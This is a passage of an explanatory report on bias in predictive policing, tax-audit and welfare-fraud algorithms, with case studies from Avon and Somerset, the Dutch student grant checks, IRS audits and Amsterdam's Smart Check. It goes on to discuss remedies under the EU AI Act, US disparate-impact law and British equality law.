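Kent Police, the first British force to try PredPol, also cancelled its contract, saying it was hard to show that the software reduced crime. But interest in prediction remains strong in the UK. According to Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition announces predictive policing prototype*, the government planned a prototype AI crime map for April 2026, with data from police, councils and social services. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, a post for the campaign group Liberty,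 cites a map of more than 70 AI tools that police use across England and Wales, including facial recognition as well as prediction.

Several British tools score people rather than places. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026) mentions problems with two of them. Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool overestimated the likelihood of reoffending, and its data contained discrimination. The data-protection regulator criticised London's Gang Matrix, which the police have since discontinued, for unfairly labelling young Black men as high-risk.

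The most detailed recent evidence concerns Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 predictive models. For *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess obtained performance data for 13 of the models and had the auditing firm Eticas review it. They wrote for WIRED and Liberty Investigates. Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports a Bristol man's legal case over the force's use of his data.

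Eticas found that most of the models wrongly flagged a high proportion of people. One model predicted burglars, and fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged would go on to offend, although the force says it never deployed that model. Data from July 2025 indicate that the model in the force's Offender Management App identifies only a third of all offenders, but that three-quarters of the people it flags do offend. If these figures count only recorded offences, the true share of offenders it identifies may be lower.

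Two models for finding children at risk of exploitation originally combined police data with information from Bristol City Council and other agencies, such as school absences and mental health concerns. The police then wanted to cover a wider area but could not reach agreements with the other councils, so they rebuilt the models on police data alone. Council staff complained that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared in the results. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. Reviewers could not find the source code, so nobody can confirm the cause, but a model built only on police records is likely to miss children the police have not met.

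The force had a "bias check app", which compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and reported no significant difference. Eticas objected that this did not test for discriminatory outcomes. Equal averages can result from enforcement bias. Suppose that 20% of white people and 10% of people of colour offend, and that police catch half of the white offenders and all of the offenders of colour. Both groups then have a recorded rate of 10%. A model trained on those records could give both groups the same average score and pass the check, although white people in this example are twice as likely to offend. The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

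## Tax audits and welfare checks, where random audits offer a comparison

Tax and benefit offices can run random audits, which police mostly cannot. They have a list of everyone who filed a return or claimed a benefit, so they can pick names at random, check those people and count how many broke the rules. Past targeting doesn't influence the rate of wrongdoing that a random audit finds. Such an audit could distinguish World A from World B, the two hypothetical worlds with identical police records, because it would find equal rates of offending in the first and unequal rates in the second.

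A random audit also supplies the missing detection rate:

detection rate = offenders found by ordinary checks / (rate in the random sample × population)

### Home visits to Dutch students

Dutch students can get a grant for living away from their parents, and the student finance agency, DUO, sends inspectors to check that they do. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers were contesting DUO's findings had a migration background. DUO then commissioned a review from the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, published as *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing Bias", 2024). DUO had found misuse by 3.6% of the 387 students it checked at random in 2014 and 3.8% of the 293 it checked at random in 2017. Among students selected through its ordinary, targeted process in 2014, it found misuse by 38.9%.

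About 248,650 students received the grant in February 2014. If 3.6% of them misused it, there were roughly 9,000 misusers. The targeted checks caught 1,240, or about 14% of that number. The random sample contained only about 14 misusers, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between 8% and 23%.

DUO chose which students to check with a simple scoring rule based on type of education, age and the distance between the student's address and their parents'. The random samples allowed a fair test of these criteria because DUO had not used the criteria to select the students in those samples. Algorithm Audit found support for using some distance bands, such as under one kilometre, but not enough support for using age or type of education.

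A follow-up, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), added official statistics on students' origins. The table gives the share of students with a non-European migration background at each stage in 2014:

| Stage | Share |
|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22% |
| Rated high-risk | 36% |
| Selected for a check | 63% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 46% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86% |

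Much of the imbalance arose after the scoring, when staff chose whom to check, a step that a better scoring rule would have left in place. The rule rated students with a non-European background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Among high-risk students, staff were then 5.5 times as likely to choose one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Their instructions were, for example, to exclude student houses and focus on students registered with relatives. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials.

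Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of misuse cases found among students with a non-European background mainly to excessive checking. That explains part of the result, but the published figures also imply that inspectors found misuse by about 60% of the students they visited in this group and 17% of the other students they visited. Checking a group more heavily would normally lower this rate, because inspectors have to visit less suspicious people. The rate may have been higher because misuse was more common in this group, because the selection criteria worked better for it, or because inspectors judged similar living arrangements differently.

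The random sample was too small to test the first explanation. It would have included about 85 students with a non-European background, and at the average rate only three of them would have been misusing the grant. Algorithm Audit could not test for bias in the visits themselves either.

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, the cabinet decided to reverse every financial penalty resulting from the targeted checks between 2012 and June 2023, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official record. DUO began the repayments in September 2025.

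### Estimating the racial gap in US tax audits

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a much larger random audit programme. From 2010 to 2014 it randomly selected about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, and examiners checked them almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these random audits, along with records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits for 2014.

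The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They checked these estimates for about 2.5 million taxpayers against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method splits each audit between the races according to the taxpayer's probability of being Black. If the IRS audits 20 taxpayers who each have a 50% probability, the method counts ten audits for each race, even when all 20 taxpayers are Black. It therefore tends to understate the gap. The second method fits a straight line to show how the audit rate rises with the probability. It tends to overstate the gap, because people with a high probability of being Black may differ in other ways that attract audits, such as having lower incomes. The errors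 were in these directions in the North Carolina data, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9, and the second gave a ratio of 4.7. The version that Elzayn and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 reports the same range.

Most of the gap is among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audits them more than four times as often as other taxpayers. This policy dates from a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that accounts for about a fifth of the gap. About 70% comes from unequal audit rates among claimants, which by the first method were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others.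 Software automatically selects most of these returns for audit, and it has no input for race.

Black claimants did tend to underreport more tax, so the researchers compared people who had underreported similar amounts. Within each racial group, they calculated:

audit rate at a given amount = share of audited people at that amount × group's audit rate / share of all people at that amount

Ordinary audits measure underreporting only among the people selected for them, but random audits can be used to estimate it for all claimants. At every level of underreporting, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than other claimants. If people who underpay by the same amount count as comparable, this difference is enforcement bias.

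### How the choice of target produced the gap

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues treated the EITC returns in the random sample as a miniature population. They ranked the returns in four ways, each time selecting the top 1.45%, which is the share of claimants the IRS actually audits:

| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audited return |
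|---|---|---|---|
| Actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

The rankings by actual amounts show what would happen with perfect prediction. The IRS could not use them, because it learns the amounts only by auditing. The last ranking produces audit rates closest to the real ones, and government documents describe the IRS's main EITC selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for credits.

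Targeting overclaimed credits finds different mistakes than targeting total underreported tax. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% listed a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. About 27% of Black claimants made this error, compared with 16% of others. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to the difference, because someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. Of the returns with the most underreported tax, 86% understated business income, and the claimants who understated it the most were disproportionately not Black. There is also no upper limit on how much income a taxpayer can understate, whereas the largest EITC payment in 2014 was $6,143.

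The simulated models learned from random audits, so past targeting cannot explain their results. The model's objective helps to create the uneven enforcement, and a different objective could reduce it. The usual problem in policing is the reverse, where uneven enforcement skews the records, which then skew the model.

Prediction errors seem to add to the gap. Perfect targeting of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points between the two audit rates, but the gap was 1.75 points under the researchers' prediction model and 1.96 under the IRS's actual selection. One reason may be that the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims for children, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers less often identify the father.

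Changing the model's objective would not necessarily make audit rates equal. The model that predicts total underreported tax selects non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, although perfect prediction would select them only about twice as often. So this model probably makes uneven errors too, but in the opposite direction, selecting Black claimants too rarely relative to others.

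### Cheap audits and expensive ones

Looking for overclaimed credits is practical for the IRS because it can check them by mail. An EITC audit costs the agency $23.09 on average, but $369.70 if the return includes substantial business income. With the number of audits fixed, switching targets would raise the share of audits with substantial business income from 3% to 93% and make the programme nearly ten times as expensive. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) also reports that budget cuts had reduced the overall audit rate from 1% of individual returns in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016, and had fallen disproportionately on the more specialised examiners.

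Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. That fits with the estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) that another dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. In the short run, though, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns.

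The IRS has since announced plans to study whether it can check more business income and deductions by mail. This could make it affordable to target underreporting of all kinds instead of focusing on overclaimed credits, but the plan does not commit the agency to that change. Congress sets the rules for the credit and the agency's budget, but it does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting, so the agency could change that priority itself.

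### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct its model by adjusting the data. The city wanted software, instead of staff, to decide which welfare applications deserved an investigation. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's Algorithm Register, the aim was to investigate fewer people unnecessarily. The tool, called Smart Check, used 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. One employee reviewed each flagged application, a second investigated it if necessary, and a third decided whether to grant the benefit.

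Amsterdam gave journalists the code, documents and test results for its welfare fraud model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", although they normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

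The table shows how the first model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also harsher on non-Dutch applicants than the staff were. The staff had a different bias and wrongly investigated women more often than men.

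By these figures, reviewers considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones. The gap could reflect real differences between the applications or how staff judged the two groups.

The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whom staff had considered worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom they had not, and less to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. In tests, the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

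The improvement did not hold in the live pilot in mid-2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to merit investigation than those staff had chosen before. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the decision to the remaining biases, including the one against women.

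Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging people was too low, which is plausible given how many of the training cases were suspicious. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. The applicants may have changed, or the model may have learned to tell apart people whom staff already suspected, which is a different task from screening everybody. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the tests for the journalists, which weakens the evidence.

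The pilot also ruled out the best comparison, because the model replaced staff screening for every application. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to staff, it could have compared the two methods on similar people. Fully investigating a random sample of all applications would have provided better training data and some evidence on whether the original difference between nationalities was real.

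### What random audits cost and what they miss

Random audits are an inefficient way to catch people who break the rules. At the rates DUO found, inspectors would have to check about 27 randomly chosen students to find one case of misuse, compared with two or three in the targeted process. Comparing groups takes far more checks. If 3% of one group and 5% of another break the rules, an agency would need to check about 1,500 people in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would find about 120 offenders and bother about 2,880 people who had done nothing wrong. Even at the IRS, random audits made up only about 2% of all audits for 2014.

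An audit can mean a home visit or a long exchange of documents. In the US, many low-income taxpayers have to wait for their refund until an audit is over, and being audited can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. Random selection spreads this burden evenly, but it doesn't make each check less intrusive.

DUO has checked students only at random since June 2023, and it has looked for a gentler method. *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a progress report from the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), describes a pilot in which DUO asked randomly chosen students to send written proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract. Many did, and the ministry plans to make these checks permanent. The ministry also wants a new risk model that is effective and does not discriminate, but says it still lacks enough clean data to validate one. Random checks will supply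 those data slowly because there are so few misusers.

Choosing people at random removes bias from the selection but not from the judgement that follows. Suppose that 3% of each group misuse a grant, and that inspectors wrongly accuse 2% of the innocent people in one group and nobody in the other. A random sample would then show a misuse rate of about 4.9% in the first group and 3% in the second. Audits by mail carry a similar risk, because the IRS generally disallows a credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply, even though that taxpayer may be eligible. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Even the IRS's intensive random audits miss some evasion, especially among the richest taxpayers.

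Random audits are hard to carry over to policing because there is no list of possible crimes to sample from. An auditor can check a tax return months later, but people file no comparable record that police could check for burglary. Officers could stop people at random, but a search shows only what somebody is carrying at that moment. Random searches might measure possession of drugs or weapons, and stopping every tenth car could measure drink-driving, but both would mean searching or testing many innocent people.

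A police force could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places instead of following a forecasting model. This would produce some records from areas the model never selects, though officers would still decide whom to stop there. Neither kind of patrol would reveal much about burglary and assault, so researchers still have to rely on victims' accounts and surveys.

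## Interviews, policy positions and laws on what should be changed

People who agree on where a bias comes from can still want opposite remedies, because they want different things from the police. Ziosi and Pruss documented such disagreements in Chicago, where they asked people what should be done in response to the crime-prediction study. That study had suggested that police protect wealthy neighbourhoods at the expense of poor ones when crime rises.

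### Eighteen interviews about one finding

Ziosi and Pruss found their first interviewees through desk research and then asked them to suggest others. They approached 62 people and interviewed 18, for 39 minutes on average. Seven came from community organisations, six were researchers (including one of the tool's developers), and five worked in or with the public sector, among them two police officers and a county commissioner. Ziosi and Pruss sorted the responses into six uses of the evidence: reform, reaffirm, reject, reveal, reframe and repair.

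People who wanted reform saw a problem with how the police work or where they go. A senior academic thought residents of violent neighbourhoods needed a better police presence. The commissioner wanted police officers and judges to have implicit bias training. Not everyone who wanted reform wanted the software, and its developer opposed using it directly to allocate patrols.

One police officer used the evidence to defend what the police already do. He said that 99% of victims in high-crime areas were Black or Brown, and added, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." This argument is circular for drug arrests, which depend on where officers look, but it is stronger for violence, because victim counts depend less on patrols.

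The leader of an organisation that helps people returning from prison rejected such tools altogether because they "cannot be neutral". The senior academic objected that nobody needed an algorithm to reach the study's conclusions about patrols.

Other interviewees wanted to reveal what the police do. One research group obtained police records through freedom-of-information requests and published its own dataset on misconduct. It also worked with victims of police violence to train a simple model on complaints, and the model identified groups of families who described similar treatment.

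The last two uses, reframe and repair, overlap. A community organiser reframed the question by asking how the information could help build healthy communities instead of reduce crime. Proposals for repair included clearing people's criminal records after some time and improving the wealth and health of poor neighbourhoods.

The interviews are good evidence that a single finding can support incompatible demands, but they can't show how common each demand is in Chicago, because people tend to refer researchers to others they know and more than two-thirds of those approached did not take part. The evidence for "reaffirm" comes mostly from one officer. Only eight interviewees had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm, and they did not all mean the same thing by "overpoliced". The tool's developers had described wealthy areas as getting more police protection, whereas community groups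 usually used the word for poor areas with too many police.

Ziosi and Pruss also state that they do not support developing this tool or similar ones "in any form". Saying so helps readers allow for their views, which seem to affect the conclusions. They write that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for predictive policing. But one interviewee from a re-entry association wanted people from those communities to help create the algorithms. Another described older Black residents who ask for more police, and thought these residents knew of no other option. That may be true of some, but a survey would be a better guide to what most residents want. In a 2020 national Gallup poll, 61% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, 20% wanted more and 19% wanted less.

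### Five positions on the remedy

Many developers want to improve the data or the model. Their best argument is that this has worked, at least in simulation, when somebody knew enough about the distortion. Filtering records by patrol frequency stopped a feedback loop, and choosing a different target reversed the racial gap in simulated tax audits. An agency can also change its software faster than its culture. The argument depends mainly on evidence about bias, because nobody can tell a correction from a new error without an estimate of the distortion. It also depends on the agency pursuing the right goal.

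A related position is to keep the tools because unaided human judgement may be worse. Mayson made this argument about judges, and the Dutch student grant checks provide some support, since staff there selected students more unevenly than the scoring rule did. The senior academic in Chicago argued that people give too much weight to an old criminal record, while a developer can make an algorithm discount it as time passes. This position also depends on evidence, and it may hold for some tools and groups of officials but not others.

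The R Street Institute, a US think tank, puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category. It calls for independent validation, bias audits and open methods, and it favours risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. The institute argues that this method avoids much of the criticism of commercial software because outsiders can inspect it. Inspection makes bias easier to find but doesn't remove it. The method uses recorded crimes to determine which features matter, so if police patrol bus stops heavily, bus stops may look more dangerous than they are.

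The institute concedes that proof of effectiveness is scarce, citing a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence. It also shows that the results depend heavily on what officers do with a prediction. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies repeatedly visited people whom an algorithm had flagged, often at night, and some of them were minors. Better records or a better model would not have made these visits harmless. The sheriff's office settled a lawsuit in 2024 by paying four residents $105,000 and ending the programme. Focused deterrence also singles out high-risk people, but it combines a warning with offers of help, and most evaluations found that it reduced violence.

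Others, including the Chicago researchers and the interviewees who collected data on misconduct, proposed using the models to audit the authorities. An audit can expose uneven enforcement without sending out extra patrols, but its value depends on having an outside benchmark. The choice of what to audit is also partly political, because an auditor who counts slow responses to burglary will find different failings from one who counts unnecessary stops.

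The argument for changing enforcement first is that it helps people now. Correcting an algorithm does nothing for someone police have already stopped without good reason, and more even enforcement will eventually produce better records too. Where agencies choose whom to check, the change can be simple, as when the Dutch student finance agency switched to random checks. Evidence can show where enforcement is uneven, but it can't settle whether police should make more cannabis arrests in white neighbourhoods, fewer in Black ones, or none at all. Each would reduce the disparity, and the choice depends on what one thinks the law should punish. People also disagree about whether patrols make an area safer. One of the Chicago researchers thought police presence alone deters crime, while a community organiser saw it only as enforcement.

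Opponents who want agencies to stop using such tools make two kinds of argument. The first is that agencies should not use a tool whose bias they cannot measure when its mistakes can deprive people of their liberty. A good random audit or field trial could answer this argument. The second is that policing is the wrong response to problems caused by poverty and segregation, or that the state should not treat people according to what they might do. A perfectly accurate tool would not satisfy people who hold this view, and might even seem worse to them because it would make the system more efficient. A practical problem with stopping is that commanders would still have to decide where to send patrols. In the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot-spot maps were usually less fair than PredPol.

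### The EU ban on predicting individual crime

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5 prohibits assessing or predicting a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" (as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) or on personality traits.

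The word "solely" considerably narrows the ban. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to the European Commission's guidelines, any other factor that takes a tool outside the ban must play a real and meaningful part in the assessment, so having an official merely approve every score should not be enough. The ban also does not cover predictions about places or administrative offences. *Recital 42*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the ban does not affect tools that customs officers use to locate drugs based on known trafficking routes.

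The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act rests on the principle that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour, so it would apply even to a profiling tool trained on perfect records. The Commission's guidelines warn that historical crime data may reinforce bias, but the legal test does not depend on whether a tool is biased. PredPol's method remains legal under Article 5 because it forecasts places rather than people, even though simulations suggest that it is prone to feedback loops.

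Tools not covered by the ban may still be high-risk. SpringLex (2024) reproduces the relevant annex, which includes law enforcement tools that assess a person's risk of offending or re-offending without relying solely on profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum says that any system that does not meet the conditions of the ban will be high-risk, which seems too broad. Draft guidelines from the European Commission include a system in this category if it predicts whether specific people will commit a crime in an area. This implies that software that forecasts only the area is not included, and so may also be exempt from the Act's rules on data.

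There is little sign that the EU AI Act's list of bans will change soon. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states that took part in the discussion saw no need to amend it. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 people and organisations that answered a public consultation suggested additions. The Commission marked several areas for further monitoring, but not place-based policing. It also concluded that cameras for detecting traffic offences do not need the high-risk label, because administrative offences usually have milder consequences. Yet traffic enforcement is one of the areas with the strongest evidence of uneven treatment.

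The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The Commission says the rules for enforcing it apply from August 2, 2026, while the Future of Privacy Forum says the ban became enforceable a year earlier. The Forum also wrote that no authority had announced any enforcement action in the ban's first year.

The high-risk requirements were also due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for tools in the annex. Tools already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore use an existing risk score for almost four more years before the data rules apply to it.

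### Data bias and feedback loops in the EU rules

The European Commission's published version of *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk tools to document where their data came from and state any assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take appropriate measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the tool's purpose.

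These duties come close to describing label bias. A developer who trains a tool on re-arrests would have to document the assumption that re-arrest is a proxy for reoffending. A strict regulator could ask for evidence that the proxy is equally accurate in every group, while a lenient one might accept a paragraph acknowledging the problem and a table of error rates.

The wording matters in a case like World A. Every police record there was correct, so the data are free of errors in the narrow sense, but they are far from complete because they leave out 250 of the 400 offenders, most of them in group 2. A developer could still say that the data are as complete "as possible", since no better records exist. Until regulators or courts interpret the article, it is uncertain which reading will prevail.

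A recital of the AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, distinguishes biases "inherent in underlying data sets" from those that arise when people use a system in the real world. This is close to the distinction between enforcement bias and algorithmic bias, but not the same, because skewed arrests and badly sampled photographs would both count as biased data.

Article 15, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The filter that Ensign and colleagues designed seems to be the kind of measure this requires. But the article may not cover some loops. For example, a developer might release a fixed risk score, police might use it for three years, and the developer might then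 build a new version from their arrests. The first version did not learn after release, but its scores may still have shaped the data for the second. Article 10 probably covers this case better, because it requires developers to look for bias especially where outputs influence future inputs.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements, which they say earlier research had paid little attention to.

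Both articles place the main duties on the developer, who doesn't decide where officers go. The 2026 amendments acknowledge that bias can also result from the actions of an organisation that uses a tool. They allow these organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but the new provision expressly does not oblige them to look for it. A separate article requires public bodies to assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. A thorough assessment could examine patrols and arrests, but it would cover the use of the tool, not the policing that produced its training data.

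A recital excludes tools for administrative tax proceedings from the Act's law enforcement category, so the Act would probably not treat a European version of the IRS's audit selection as a high-risk law enforcement tool. Welfare tools are more likely to be covered. In its 2026 review, the Commission listed an algorithm that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud as an example of an incident under the annex's heading for essential services.

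### Disparate impact and local bans in the United States

The doctrine of disparate impact in US civil rights law could apply to both biased records and biased models. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it burdens one racial group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A court would not have to decide whether the patrols or the software caused the disparity. The doctrine suits enforcement bias better than a test of intent does, because enforcement bias often arises without provable hostility.

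The US federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to stop prioritising their enforcement. That December the Department of Justice repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to organisations that receive federal money, including many police departments. Private citizens had relied on the government to enforce those provisions because a 2001 Supreme Court ruling prevented them from suing under the provisions themselves. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but it is hard to prove against a police commander who follows a predictive map or a developer who fits a model in good faith.

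The change also ran counter to what some members of Congress had urged in 2024. According to the R Street Institute, they asked the department to stop funding predictive policing until police could show they would not use it in discriminatory ways.

The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local authorities over practices with a discriminatory effect. In *Central Austin Neighborhood Association v. City of Chicago*, a 2011 case, residents alleged that the way the city deployed its officers led to slower emergency responses in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Their claim concerned enforcement bias in the form of too little policing, and no algorithm was involved.

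In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. New Orleans and Oakland adopted bans soon afterward. The Santa Cruz ordinance lets the council approve a tool if it finds that both the technology and its data have a sound scientific basis and will not perpetuate bias. It names the data separately from the technology, which few rules do, but it does not require the police to change how they patrol.

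### Britain since Amnesty's report

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK called for a ban in *Automated Racism*, which reported that at least 33 police forces had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used tools that predict where crime will happen, and 11 tools that assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools rely on records of discriminatory policing and send officers back to the same communities. It wanted to prohibit both kinds, whereas the EU bans only some of the tools that assess individuals.

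In June 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing, but the House of Commons passed the bill without it. The government's police reform white paper of January 2026 instead promised more than £115 million over three years to expand police use of AI. It also promised a public register of the tools and the checks on their reliability. A register would have helped with Avon and Somerset's models, whose performance became public only after journalists obtained the data. It would be less useful for finding enforcement bias if the checks only compare predictions with police records.

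Existing equality law is broader than either side's proposals. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, and requires public authorities to consider how their work affects different groups. This duty covers both patrol plans and software. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Testing was a sensible response in that case because a developer can check a face match against the person's true identity. The same kind of test for a risk score trained on arrests would compare the score with another police record, which may reflect the same enforcement bias.

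### What testing the model alone can satisfy

A developer with only the model and the police records could meet many of the technical demands in these laws, but not all of them:

| Question | Can the developer answer it from the model and records? |
|---|---|
| Does the tool predict re-arrest equally well in each group? | Yes, if the records include group membership |
| Do small errors in the data change the scores much? | Yes |
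| Does re-arrest reflect reoffending equally well in each group? | No, this takes a survey or another outside benchmark |
| Will patrols based on the forecasts skew the next records? | Only in a simulation, unless the police supply patrol data |
| Would police arrest different people without the tool? | No, this takes a field trial or a similar comparison |

The EU's rules on sensitive data make the first question easier to answer, because they let developers use ethnicity to compare groups. A strict reading of Article 10 would make the most difference to the third question. If regulators required evidence that the label reflects conduct, a developer would have to find a benchmark, choose another label or withdraw the tool. Adjusting the model until its error rates matched across groups would not be enough to comply.

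Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies can also get access to the documents that developers must keep, when the bodies need them for their work. Those documents could reveal a weak assumption about arrests, but would not normally show where officers had been. Police forces are the obvious source for that information, and a developer could make patrol logs a condition of installing the software. But Jabri found that not every force keeps such logs.
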